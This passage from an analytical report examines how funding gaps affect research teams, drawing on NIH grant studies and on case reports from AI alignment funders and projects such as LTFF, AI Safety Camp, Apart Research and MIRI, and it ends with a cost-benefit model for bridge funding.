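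Congress responded by limiting up-front payments in fiscal 2026 to the 2025 level. The president's 2027 budget request proposes paying all new and renewed research project grants up front, which would be much closer to the sudden switch in the table. The effects so far have been uneven. In October 2026, NIH (2026) announced a record number of grants for early-career investigators, even though its total number of awards had fallen for a second year.

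### Short-term money between grants

Bridge funding can keep a team together for a few months between grants without committing the funder to a longer grant. The Good Science Project suggests that NIH could support labs with a single R01 for up to six months after the grant expires, and deduct the cost from the renewal if there is one. Labs with a second R01 need this less because they can often pay people from the other grant.

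Most of the cost of bridge funding would come from labs that never win their renewal. Suppose NIH gives 100 labs six months of full funding each and half are later renewed. The other 50 will have received a combined 25 years of funding, enough for five five-year grants. If 90 are renewed, the cost falls to one five-year grant.

The benefit to staff also depends on how many labs are renewed. In Tham and colleagues' data, labs with one R01 had about seven staff each, and a funding gap pushed about 3% of those staff out of US employment. Bridge funding could therefore keep at most about 10 people in work if 50 labs were renewed, or 19 if 90 were. Bridge funding is much better value when a project has a strong score and is only waiting for a budget than when reviewers have turned it down. Staff at labs that are not renewed would also gain time to find other jobs, as staff do during HHMI's two-year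 wind-down.

If postdocs leave because the PI cannot promise them a salary, bridge money that arrives after the grant expires will come too late to keep some of them. NIH would have to guarantee the money beforehand.

NIH's R56 award is a form of bridge funding for applications that narrowly fail. It pays for a year or two of further work so that the PI can collect more data and apply again. PIs cannot apply for an R56 directly, because NIH's institutes choose recipients from the R01 applications they have not funded. This selection makes the award's effect hard to measure. If R56 holders often go on to win an R01, the money may have helped, or the institutes may have picked the applications most likely to succeed anyway. A convincing study would need to compare R56 holders with applicants who had equally good scores and prospects but got no R56.

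Traag and colleagues found a weaker Matthew effect at Canada's health research agency, and suggest that one reason may be the bridge grants it gives to some highly ranked but unsuccessful applicants. The evidence is only suggestive, because the agency differs from the other funders in many ways and the study did not follow the bridge grants separately.

Many universities also support researchers between grants, and they use NIH's past awards to estimate how much money they will need. AAMC reports that in fiscal 2025 and 2026, NIH made awards so late that universities did not know which grants it would fund until near the end of the year. They had to plan their own support when it was hardest to predict who would need it.

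Traag and colleagues also propose cheaper ways to help applicants who narrowly miss funding. Funders could give them detailed feedback, offer mentoring or training for the next application, or fast-track highly ranked proposals when they are resubmitted. In their study, unsuccessful applicants fell behind mainly because fewer of them applied again, and these measures address that problem.

With a fixed budget, however, every rejected applicant who returns and wins takes a grant from someone else. The research improves only if the people who return are better than those they replace. Traag and colleagues suspect that the rejected applicants who already reapply are mostly those whose work has gone well. If so, those who don't reapply may be weaker on average. Their proposal is therefore more convincing for applicants who scored well but gave up than as a general effort to attract more applications.

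## Case reports from alignment projects whose funding stopped

Alignment research outside the large AI companies depends mostly on private donors. Many of their grants are shorter than an R01, and a donor's finances or priorities can change before a project ends. Economists have not studied these projects the way they have studied NIH labs, so the evidence is a handful of accounts by people who ran or funded them.

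### Who pays, and for how long

The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and are as of 1 November 2026. They cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training as well as alignment research. Many are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
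| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | – | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | 88 | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | $11 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2 million | 20 | $4 million |

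Five other funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $270 million between them in 2026.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 70% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, so a project with grants from both funders may depend on one donor more than it appears to.

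No funder or database seems to publish the share that goes to individuals and small teams. The three funders in the table that specialise in small grants are BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $23 million in 2026, a little over 1% of the total. The true share must be higher, because the larger funders make some small grants too.

Published grant lengths range from a few months to three years. BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, offers seed grants for 6 to 12 months. The science foundation Schmidt Sciences offered funding for one to two years in its latest AI safety call. LTFF's March 2024 payout report, *Long-Term Future Fund*, describes a $40,680 grant for nine months of a student's tuition at Stanford. Larger organisations get far larger grants, but these don't always last much longer. Coefficient gave the research lab Redwood Research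 more than $70 million for two years and BlueDot $25.6 million for three.

Unlike NIH, these funders do not appear to hold separate competitions for renewals. A project that needs more money usually has to apply again alongside new projects, or persuade a funder that chooses its own grantees. SFF and Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools money from several donors, use the S-Process. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), evaluators rank the projects and each donor decides how much to trust each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost.

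Projects that evaluators rank well may still go unfunded. The head of the company that runs SFF's rounds acknowledged that its 2026 process had delayed decisions and left some applications unfunded that evaluators had recommended. On 3 October, three days after announcing its grants, SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund the alignment researcher John Wentworth because it objected to some of his public statements. He had received an earlier grant, but SFF's donors would not pay the rest.

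Some funders can pay sooner. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. Between SFF's rounds, about 40 people can approve "speculation grants", each from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who decide what to support. It lists two such grants to Lyptus Research in April 2026, totaling $150,000, as bridge funding.

### The FTX collapse and AI Safety Camp

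The FTX Future Fund was the grant-making body of a cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022, and its team resigned on 11 November that year, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Grantees had no warning. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, says that some academics never received the money the fund had promised, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* notes that $500 million of this went to one company, Anthropic.

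One of the groups with FTX money was AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers work in teams on a research project for about three months. According to *Funding case*, an appeal to donors by its organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, they had already received the money but froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors claimed it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. This was probably the same money, since those salaries would come to $252,000 at the camp's rate of $7,000 per person per month.

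The operations coordinator had to leave. Ellen and Linsefors ran the next camp, the ninth, as volunteers, with about 150 participants. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but they could spend it only on participants' stipends.

The camp struggled to replace its lost funding. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy turned down a brief request to cover the frozen funds, though it records $753,162 in support for other former Future Fund grantees who were planning a career change. An evaluator who had assessed the camp for both SFF and LTFF was too busy to look at it closely again, but guessed that most of its new projects would not interest him much. The organisers partly blame themselves, since they had spent little time explaining their work to funders and had publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies.

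FTX's grantees did nothing to cause its collapse, so their sudden loss of funding is better evidence of the effect of losing money than an ordinary rejection would be. The camp's failure to find other support is harder to interpret, because funders had doubts about its projects.

Donors eventually provided just enough for a cheap version of the tenth camp, which the organisers had priced at $58,000, compared with $313,000 for a normal camp. The smaller budget covered two organisers for four months, but not stipends, continuing support for the teams, or time to evaluate the programme.

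The organisers needed funding again the next year and appealed for it in *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (Remmelt, 2025). They asked for anything from $15,000, which would keep the organisers available and support ten projects, to $300,000, which would support 40 projects with stipends. In the full version of this second *Funding case*, they argue that restarting the camp after its organisers had taken other jobs would cost more than keeping it going. The eleventh camp ran from January to April 2026, according to *AI Safety Camp 11*.

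The camp therefore survived, but the coordinator left and two people worked for months without pay. None of this would appear in a list of the camp's editions, which would show no interruption.

### Shortages and closure at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years one of the main sources of small grants for alignment research. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, totalling $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 per grant.

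In 2023 the fund's income became uncertain, and it put on hold the lowest-ranked 40% or so of the grants that were good enough to fund. Some applicants did not know this. One wrote in the comments on the same *Long-Term Future Fund* payout report that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the following four months without a reply. A fund manager apologised. Four months of silence may have much the same effect as a rejection on someone deciding whether to take another job.

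LTFF then appealed for about $2.7 million to cover six months and received about $3.3 million, including matching money from Open Philanthropy. Linch reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund was no longer very short of money for that period, though it could still make good use of more.

The recovery did not last. LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth $5–6 million, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

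LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed, and its managers thought closing was the right decision. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of them explains that other funders had begun to make many similar grants, and that the managers thought they could do more good with other work. Many of the grants this manager liked best also created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund, because they went to individuals, companies, or work close to politics.

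The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. With applicants' permission, they also passed almost all live applications to Lightcone Commons. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises grants that are "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure".

Applicants still had to wait. Lightcone Commons closed its first round on 23 August and expected to have recommendations two months later. By the start of November it had published no results, although at least one applicant had received a decision. The Transformative AI Fund had not published any grants either.

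### Public appeals by Apart Research and MIRI

LTFF's shortage contributed to a crisis at Apart Research, which runs weekend research events and helps the most promising participants turn their ideas into papers. In 2025, Apart asked the public for $954,800 to pay eight staff and run its programmes for a year, 40% more than it had raised in the previous 12 months. Its existing funding was due to run out in June. A donor noticed that Apart had 21 days left to raise the money and had so far received $346 on Manifund.

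Apart replied at length in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. It had been confident of another LTFF grant because it had exceeded the goals of its last one. Apart wrote that its application was the second-highest-rated its LTFF evaluator had handled, but that the fund could not afford a grant of that size. LTFF gave away only $1.2 million in all of 2025. Apart's general grants from various funders had usually been between $90,000 and $400,000, and a grant at the top of that range would have used up a third of LTFF's total for the year.

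By this account, Apart narrowly failed for reasons that had little to do with its work. Apart also admits that it misjudged LTFF's finances and could have launched the public campaign earlier. Funders had been slow to answer, which left Apart little time to make other plans.

Apart had many sponsors and research grants, but most paid for particular events or projects. It depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF for its general running costs, so it was more like a lab with one R01 than one would expect from the number of its funders. FAR.AI, a larger research organisation, was better protected. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters for 2025. One of them, the AI Safety Fund, is now spending the last of its money on narrowly defined projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, but FAR.AI still has the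 other four.

Apart Research had warned that $120,000 would save it only if it cut staff and all its programmes, and that it needed $238,700 to continue for three months. One Manifund regrantor gave $100,000, and other donors contributed. After the campaign, Apart reorganised. Its founder, Esben Kran, became chairman and interim chief executive, mainly to find a permanent replacement, while also building a for-profit sister company. Apart's main programme survived. By the time of a later appeal, *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI*, it was again offering newcomers a route from weekend events to research fellowships.

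The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recovered more quickly. It aimed to raise $6 million at the end of 2025 and fell well short, so its staff expected to spend much of 2026 looking for money. In January a donor offered $2.9 million to make up the difference, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together, these two donors gave more than four times as much as the roughly 350 people who contributed to the original fundraiser. MIRI was never close to shutting down, but its case shows that an organisation's prospects can change greatly in a few weeks when they depend on a few rich people.

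### A British programme stopped by its director

Government funders can change direction too. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims to use mathematical proofs to make AI safe to deploy. Its Technical Area 2 was to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered one £18 million grant to an organisation that would host all of this research. ARIA had already paid a few teams to develop full proposals, but anyone could apply by 1 October 2025.

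Shortly before the deadline, ARIA cancelled the competition. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gives his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. He told colleagues that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, he quickly agreed.

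Applicants lost the chance to compete for a grant, though no team lost one it had already won. Some had also prepared proposals without being paid by ARIA. Dalrymple explained why he thought the research was no longer worth funding, but he was defending his own decision, and the applicants may have disagreed.

ARIA later also dropped a planned round of grants for testing the technology in physical systems such as energy grids. It let the teams already working on such applications finish on schedule, and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It left contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged. This protected current grant holders, unlike NIH's terminations of active grants in 2025.

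The money stayed in the field but was redirected to different research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a new call, open until 1 July 2026, for teams to verify security-critical software and hardware or test them by attacking them. A team that had planned to develop specialised AI models could compete again only if it could change its subject.

### Missing data on grantees

These cases are few and probably not typical. AI Safety Camp, Apart and MIRI all had supporters they could appeal to, whereas a researcher whose nine-month grant runs out may take another job and never write about it. Organisations asking for money also have a reason to stress how much harm a shortage would do.

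A database of grants could help find less publicised cases. Manifund launched one, Trace, in August 2026, and by November it covered more than 4,900 grants and $3.5 billion in AI safety funding. *Announcing Trace* describes it as a way to find out how much money an organisation has raised and from whom. Trace does not track what recipients went on to produce, and no public dataset appears to link alignment grants to later research.

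The funding histories are also incomplete. LTFF's public database lists 700 grants, but the fund made about 823, so roughly 15% are missing. Coefficient's public database leaves out a $160 million grant announced in July 2026. For some funders that do not report their grants, Manifund enters its own estimate of the total. If a researcher's record stops after one grant, the money may have run out, or the database may be missing the next grant.

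Grantees and funders do publish some results of their own. AI Safety Camp calculates that projects begun at its camps later won $1.4 million in grants, although 43% of that went to a single policy project. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund points to Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received the $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund argues that a few such successes can prove its programme's value. They may justify the cost, but they don't show how Timaeus would have done without its first grant, or what happened to similar groups that never got one.

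Records of unsuccessful applicants would be more useful. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of small grants for projects that large funders tend to overlook. By July 2026 the round had funded 33 of 581 applications, and reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 were among those 91, 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Someone could follow both groups and compare how many were still doing research a few years later. But with so few projects, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

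## What the grant studies imply for funding alignment projects

No study has measured what a funding gap does to an alignment project. How well the biomedical evidence applies depends on why gaps did harm in NIH labs and whether the same causes are present in alignment research. Some of those causes are probably stronger in alignment research and others weaker.

### Which causes of harm carry over

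Tham and colleagues found lasting harm only in labs with one R01. This finding applies most directly to alignment projects, because some alignment teams also depend on a single grant. *Oliver Habryka*, a profile on the funding platform Manifund, lists Cadenza Labs, which studies the internal workings of AI models and was looking for money to continue because its LTFF grant had ended.

Independent alignment researchers may be more vulnerable to funding gaps than the PIs in the NIH studies, because they do a PI's job without the university contract that protected those PIs when renewals came late. The effective altruism community funds much of this work. Even highly capable individuals there usually get about 12 months of funding at a time, according to *ryancarey's shortform*. An alignment project could therefore lose its leader during a funding gap in which an NIH lab would lose a postdoc.

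Alignment funders can decide much faster than NIH. Bergal and colleagues report that LTFF's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. One independent researcher wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that each application took about a day to write and that a decision took about a month. But LTFF later kept some applicants waiting for months. A fast decision also helps less once the money has run out, because short gaps harmed careers in the NIH labs as much as long ones did.

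The availability of replacement money is harder to judge. New funders have entered the field, but a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* pointed out that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. That funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still supplies most of the money. A team that loses its support can apply elsewhere, but few other funders could replace a large grant.

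Alignment projects probably lose less equipment in a funding gap than biomedical labs do. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) compared 244 lab heads who lost equipment or materials in about 100 fires, malfunctions and other disasters at research institutions with similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average, and their output showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. The lasting damage came from losing things they had made themselves, such as genetically engineered animals, while losing equipment they could buy again reduced output for two years at most.

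A team can regain access to rented computing as soon as it can pay, just as labs can buy equipment again. Its own code, datasets and trained models are more like the engineered animals, but they are easy to copy and store. A funding gap should therefore delay experiments more than it destroys the means to run them.

Unwritten knowledge is harder to protect. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with the wartime bombing of research facilities. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the drop persisted. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. The dismissals removed leading scientists who would have attracted others, so losing a junior researcher should do less damage. But a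 three-person alignment team that loses one member loses a third of its staff, and perhaps the only person who knows why an earlier experiment failed.

### Where alignment researchers go

The best evidence on what happens after short alignment grants comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. In 2024, 36 fellows continued their research for four months after the main programme. They had to find their own funding, generally from LTFF or Open Philanthropy. About five months after the extension ended, MATS collected information from 18 of them.

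Of the 18 people, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no job. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, and another four were doing some related work. Many had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person had joined one in a technical role outside safety.

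Three people out of 18 is too few for a reliable unemployment rate. The true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%, even if the people who replied were typical. The survey also has no comparison group whose funding continued, so it cannot show how many would have been out of work anyway. MATS partly blames the unemployment on its own career support and the shortage of safety jobs.

A larger survey by MATS in 2024 had similar results. It received responses from 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 46% of the total. Of those who responded, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment, including safety jobs at AI companies, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one reported working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Another had spent years applying for safety jobs and found short-term grants "too stressful". MATS now says about 80% of its alumni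 work directly in AI safety or security.

These figures probably understate how often people leave, because those who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is a rare account by someone who left. Its author had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, but two later applications failed.

Newcomers in 2024 were therefore at greater risk of getting no job offer at all than of being tempted away by an AI company. Established researchers are in a different position. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that leading labs struggle to keep their best researchers even with enormous pay. A few months of bridge funding is unlikely to keep someone offered that much.

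### Are moves to AI companies a loss?

One reason to call such moves a loss is that companies may narrow what people work on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (2026), a review of research on innovation, describes Jurowetzki and colleagues' study of 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. The longer they spent in industry, the less cited, disruptive and novel their work became. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites other studies that found industrial AI research concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods.

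*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that speculative or long-term work inside a company will always struggle to compete with projects that make money. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to a fund for outside researchers and says that no single organisation can ensure the safety of highly capable AI. AI companies employ many people, but few of them work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that those who do might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

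However, a researcher who joins a company's safety team can keep working on alignment, often with more computing power and better access to the newest models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* itself names alignment as an area where companies concentrate. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that, after accounting for topic, the odds of being among the 1% most cited were about 4.5 times as high for company papers on generative AI as for university papers. Companies' share of citations was even larger in safety and reliability research. Researchers also move back to universities, so a departure need not be permanent.

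The citation evidence cannot settle the matter, because companies hire people who were already successful and a company's fame may attract citations to their papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that industry-funded papers also tend to cite one another. Publication records, however, understate industry research because companies keep some of their work private. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences had fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. A researcher who stops publishing may still be making a company's models safer, although nobody outside the company can check or build on the work.

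None of these studies follows alignment researchers in particular. When a researcher leaves an alignment project, the work they do next matters more to a funder than the type of employer they join. The project loses a member either way, but the field also loses one if they move to capabilities work, and may lose little if they join a company's safety team.

### When bridge funding pays

Suppose a team costs $30,000 a month, and its grant will run out six months before it hears about a renewal. A funder could keep it together with a bridge of $180,000. If the renewal succeeds, the funder deducts the bridge from the new grant, so it costs nothing extra. If the renewal fails, the funder has spent $180,000 on a project that then closes. The bridge is worth paying when:

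p × d × c > (1 − p) × b

Here *p* is the chance of renewal, *d* is the number of extra departures a gap would cause, *c* is the cost of each departure and *b* is the cost of the bridge. The left side is the expected saving from keeping people, and the right side is the expected loss on projects that close.

Suppose each departure costs $80,000 in recruitment, training and lost time. If one person would leave because of a gap, the bridge is worth funding when the chance of renewal is above 69%. At 69%, both sides of the formula equal about $55,000. The table gives the minimum chance of renewal for other cases.

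| Extra departures caused by a gap | Six-month bridge ($180,000) | Two-month bridge ($60,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 65% |
| 0.24 | 90% | 76% |

The figure of 0.4 comes from the NIH labs. Late renewals initially reduced university employment by 5 percentage points, and Tham and colleagues put the average single-R01 lab at about eight people, so a gap pushed about 0.4 people per lab out of university work (8 × 0.05). A lab probably loses more people, because Tham and colleagues also found more moves to new university jobs, and people who make those moves still count as university employees. The figure of 0.24 counts only people who stopped working in the United States (8 × 0.03) and is closer to the permanent loss to research.

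To justify the same bridge funding for a small alignment team, a gap would have to raise each person's chance of leaving by much more than it did in the NIH labs. At the labs' rate of 5 percentage points, a three-person team would lose an average of 0.15 extra people, and renewal would have to be 94% certain to justify the bridge. For the team to lose one extra person on average, the gap would have to raise each member's chance of leaving by 33 points. This is possible if everyone's contract ends with the grant, but nobody has measured it. A funder could at least ask the team who would have to leave and when.

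Typical success rates are well below most of these thresholds. NIH funded fewer than half of R01 renewal applications between 2005 and 2018. In 2022 and early 2023, LTFF accepted 37% of all applications, and half of those it did not reject at once, though these included new projects. With a 50% chance of renewal, the six-month bridge is worthwhile only if a gap would cause the team to lose more than 2.25 people. On these figures, a funder should reserve long bridges for projects it is almost sure to renew.

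The formula leaves out the value of the research a team does during the bridge, so it makes bridging look worse than it is. If that work is worth half what it costs, a failed renewal wastes $90,000 instead of $180,000, and the threshold for 0.4 departures falls from 85% to 74%. The new results could also improve the team's next application. Even if the renewal fails, the bridge gives staff six months' pay while they look for other jobs.

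The formula also assumes that the bridge prevents every extra departure. Some people will leave anyway, because they still won't know whether they will have a job afterwards. If the bridge keeps only half of the 0.4 people who would have left, the threshold rises from 85% to 92%.

### Alternatives to a bridge

Suppose a funder supports ten teams on one-year grants at $30,000 a month each, and will eventually renew seven of them. The table compares the extra money the funder would spend on the three teams it does not renew.

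| Option | Extra spending on the three teams | What it gives the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decide three months before grants end | $0 | Three months to look for work while still paid |
| Start renewals three months before old grants end | $0 | The same, and renewed teams can already use their new money |
| Three months' paid notice after a refusal | $270,000 | Guaranteed pay while a project winds down |
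| Six-month bridge for every team | $540,000 | Six months' pay, but no certainty about the next grant |
| Two-year grants instead of one-year grants | $1,080,000 | A second year of secure pay |

Deciding on renewals earlier is the cheapest protection against a lapse, but it means judging a one-year project after eight or nine months, which may be too soon if the main experiment finishes in month eleven. The decision also has to come before staff commit to other jobs. Tham and colleagues describe a rule that gave staff six months' notice, under which a decision three months before the grant ends would still be too late.

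Fixed application rounds can make early decisions harder. In a discussion on *Uncommon career advice*, one grantee said rounds make it easier to compare a rejected project with the ones that won. But a grantmaker in the same discussion said many of their most valuable grants needed a very fast answer. A funder could use rounds for new projects and decide on existing ones whenever their grants are about to end.

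Overlapping grants give a team new money before its old grant ends. With only an early decision, the team may be unable to sign a contract or rent computing. NIH serves the same purpose by letting teams spend before a new grant starts. The funder doesn't have to pay for the same work twice, but it must make the money available sooner.

A second funder protects a team only if the two funders can decide differently. If each has an independent 70% chance of renewing its support, the chance that both refuse is 9%, compared with 30% for a team with one funder. If both rely on the same donor's money or the same evaluator's opinion, the risk may stay close to 30%. The team also needs each grant to be flexible enough to cover salaries when the other ends. Most of Apart Research's grants were not that flexible.

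Paid notice suits projects whose renewal is doubtful, because bridge funding would probably not lead to a new grant. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* says Open Philanthropy gives "exit grants" to organisations it stops supporting, and Howard Hughes investigators who are not renewed get two more years of funding. If the funder promises the notice in advance, staff have less reason to leave before the decision. The team can also use the notice period to document its code and write up failed experiments, so that some of its knowledge remains after its members leave.

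Longer grants waste more money when a funder has chosen badly, but they need fewer renewals, which leaves fewer points at which funding can be late. If 20% of renewals have a gap, as with R01s, a researcher working for four years on one-year grants needs three renewals and has a 49% chance of at least one gap. With two-year grants, the researcher needs only one renewal, and the chance is 20%.

### Short grants in a fast-changing field

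The best argument for short alignment grants is that a good project can become pointless within a year or two. ARIA's programme director concluded that this had happened to the specialised AI models in the competition he cancelled. A funder that had promised five years of money for such models would have had to break its promise or pay for work it no longer wanted.

Short grants also let a funder try more people. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. For $1 million, a funder could pay for 40 such pilots and then support the best. Some recipients may never need a second grant. *Grantees* asks whether everyone treats grants as temporary stepping stones towards a job. For someone who does, the end of a grant can be a success.

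Some evidence suggests that a break does less harm when the old work is already outdated. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that scientists in older labs who lost specialised equipment often changed direction and recovered, while those in newer labs did not. They think much of what the older labs lost was already obsolete, though they acknowledge that scientists in older labs may also have been more senior and had better access to resources. Alignment methods may become obsolete much faster than laboratory equipment.

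But a researcher can change direction without losing their salary, as Howard Hughes investigators could. A series of short grants can even discourage such changes, as in Manso's model, because someone who must show results in six months has good reason to choose a safe project.

ryancarey makes a further argument for grants of two to five years. Some people have applied every year and never been refused, so a longer commitment to them would carry little risk, and they would probably return money they didn't need. Job security matters more to people as they get older or have children, and offering it may cost less than raising their pay. This argument is strongest for researchers with a long record. It gives a funder little reason to promise three years to someone who has never run a project.

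A sensible compromise is to give newcomers a short first grant as a pilot, decide on the next grant before it ends, and then offer two or three years of flexible funding to those who have done well. The flexible funding would leave less money for new people. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* reports that its author, an independent researcher, expected to make about $90,000 in the year it was written. Three years at that rate would cost as much as nearly 11 pilots of $25,000. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many pilots lead to a researcher worth supporting for longer, and alignment funders do not appear to have published that figure.
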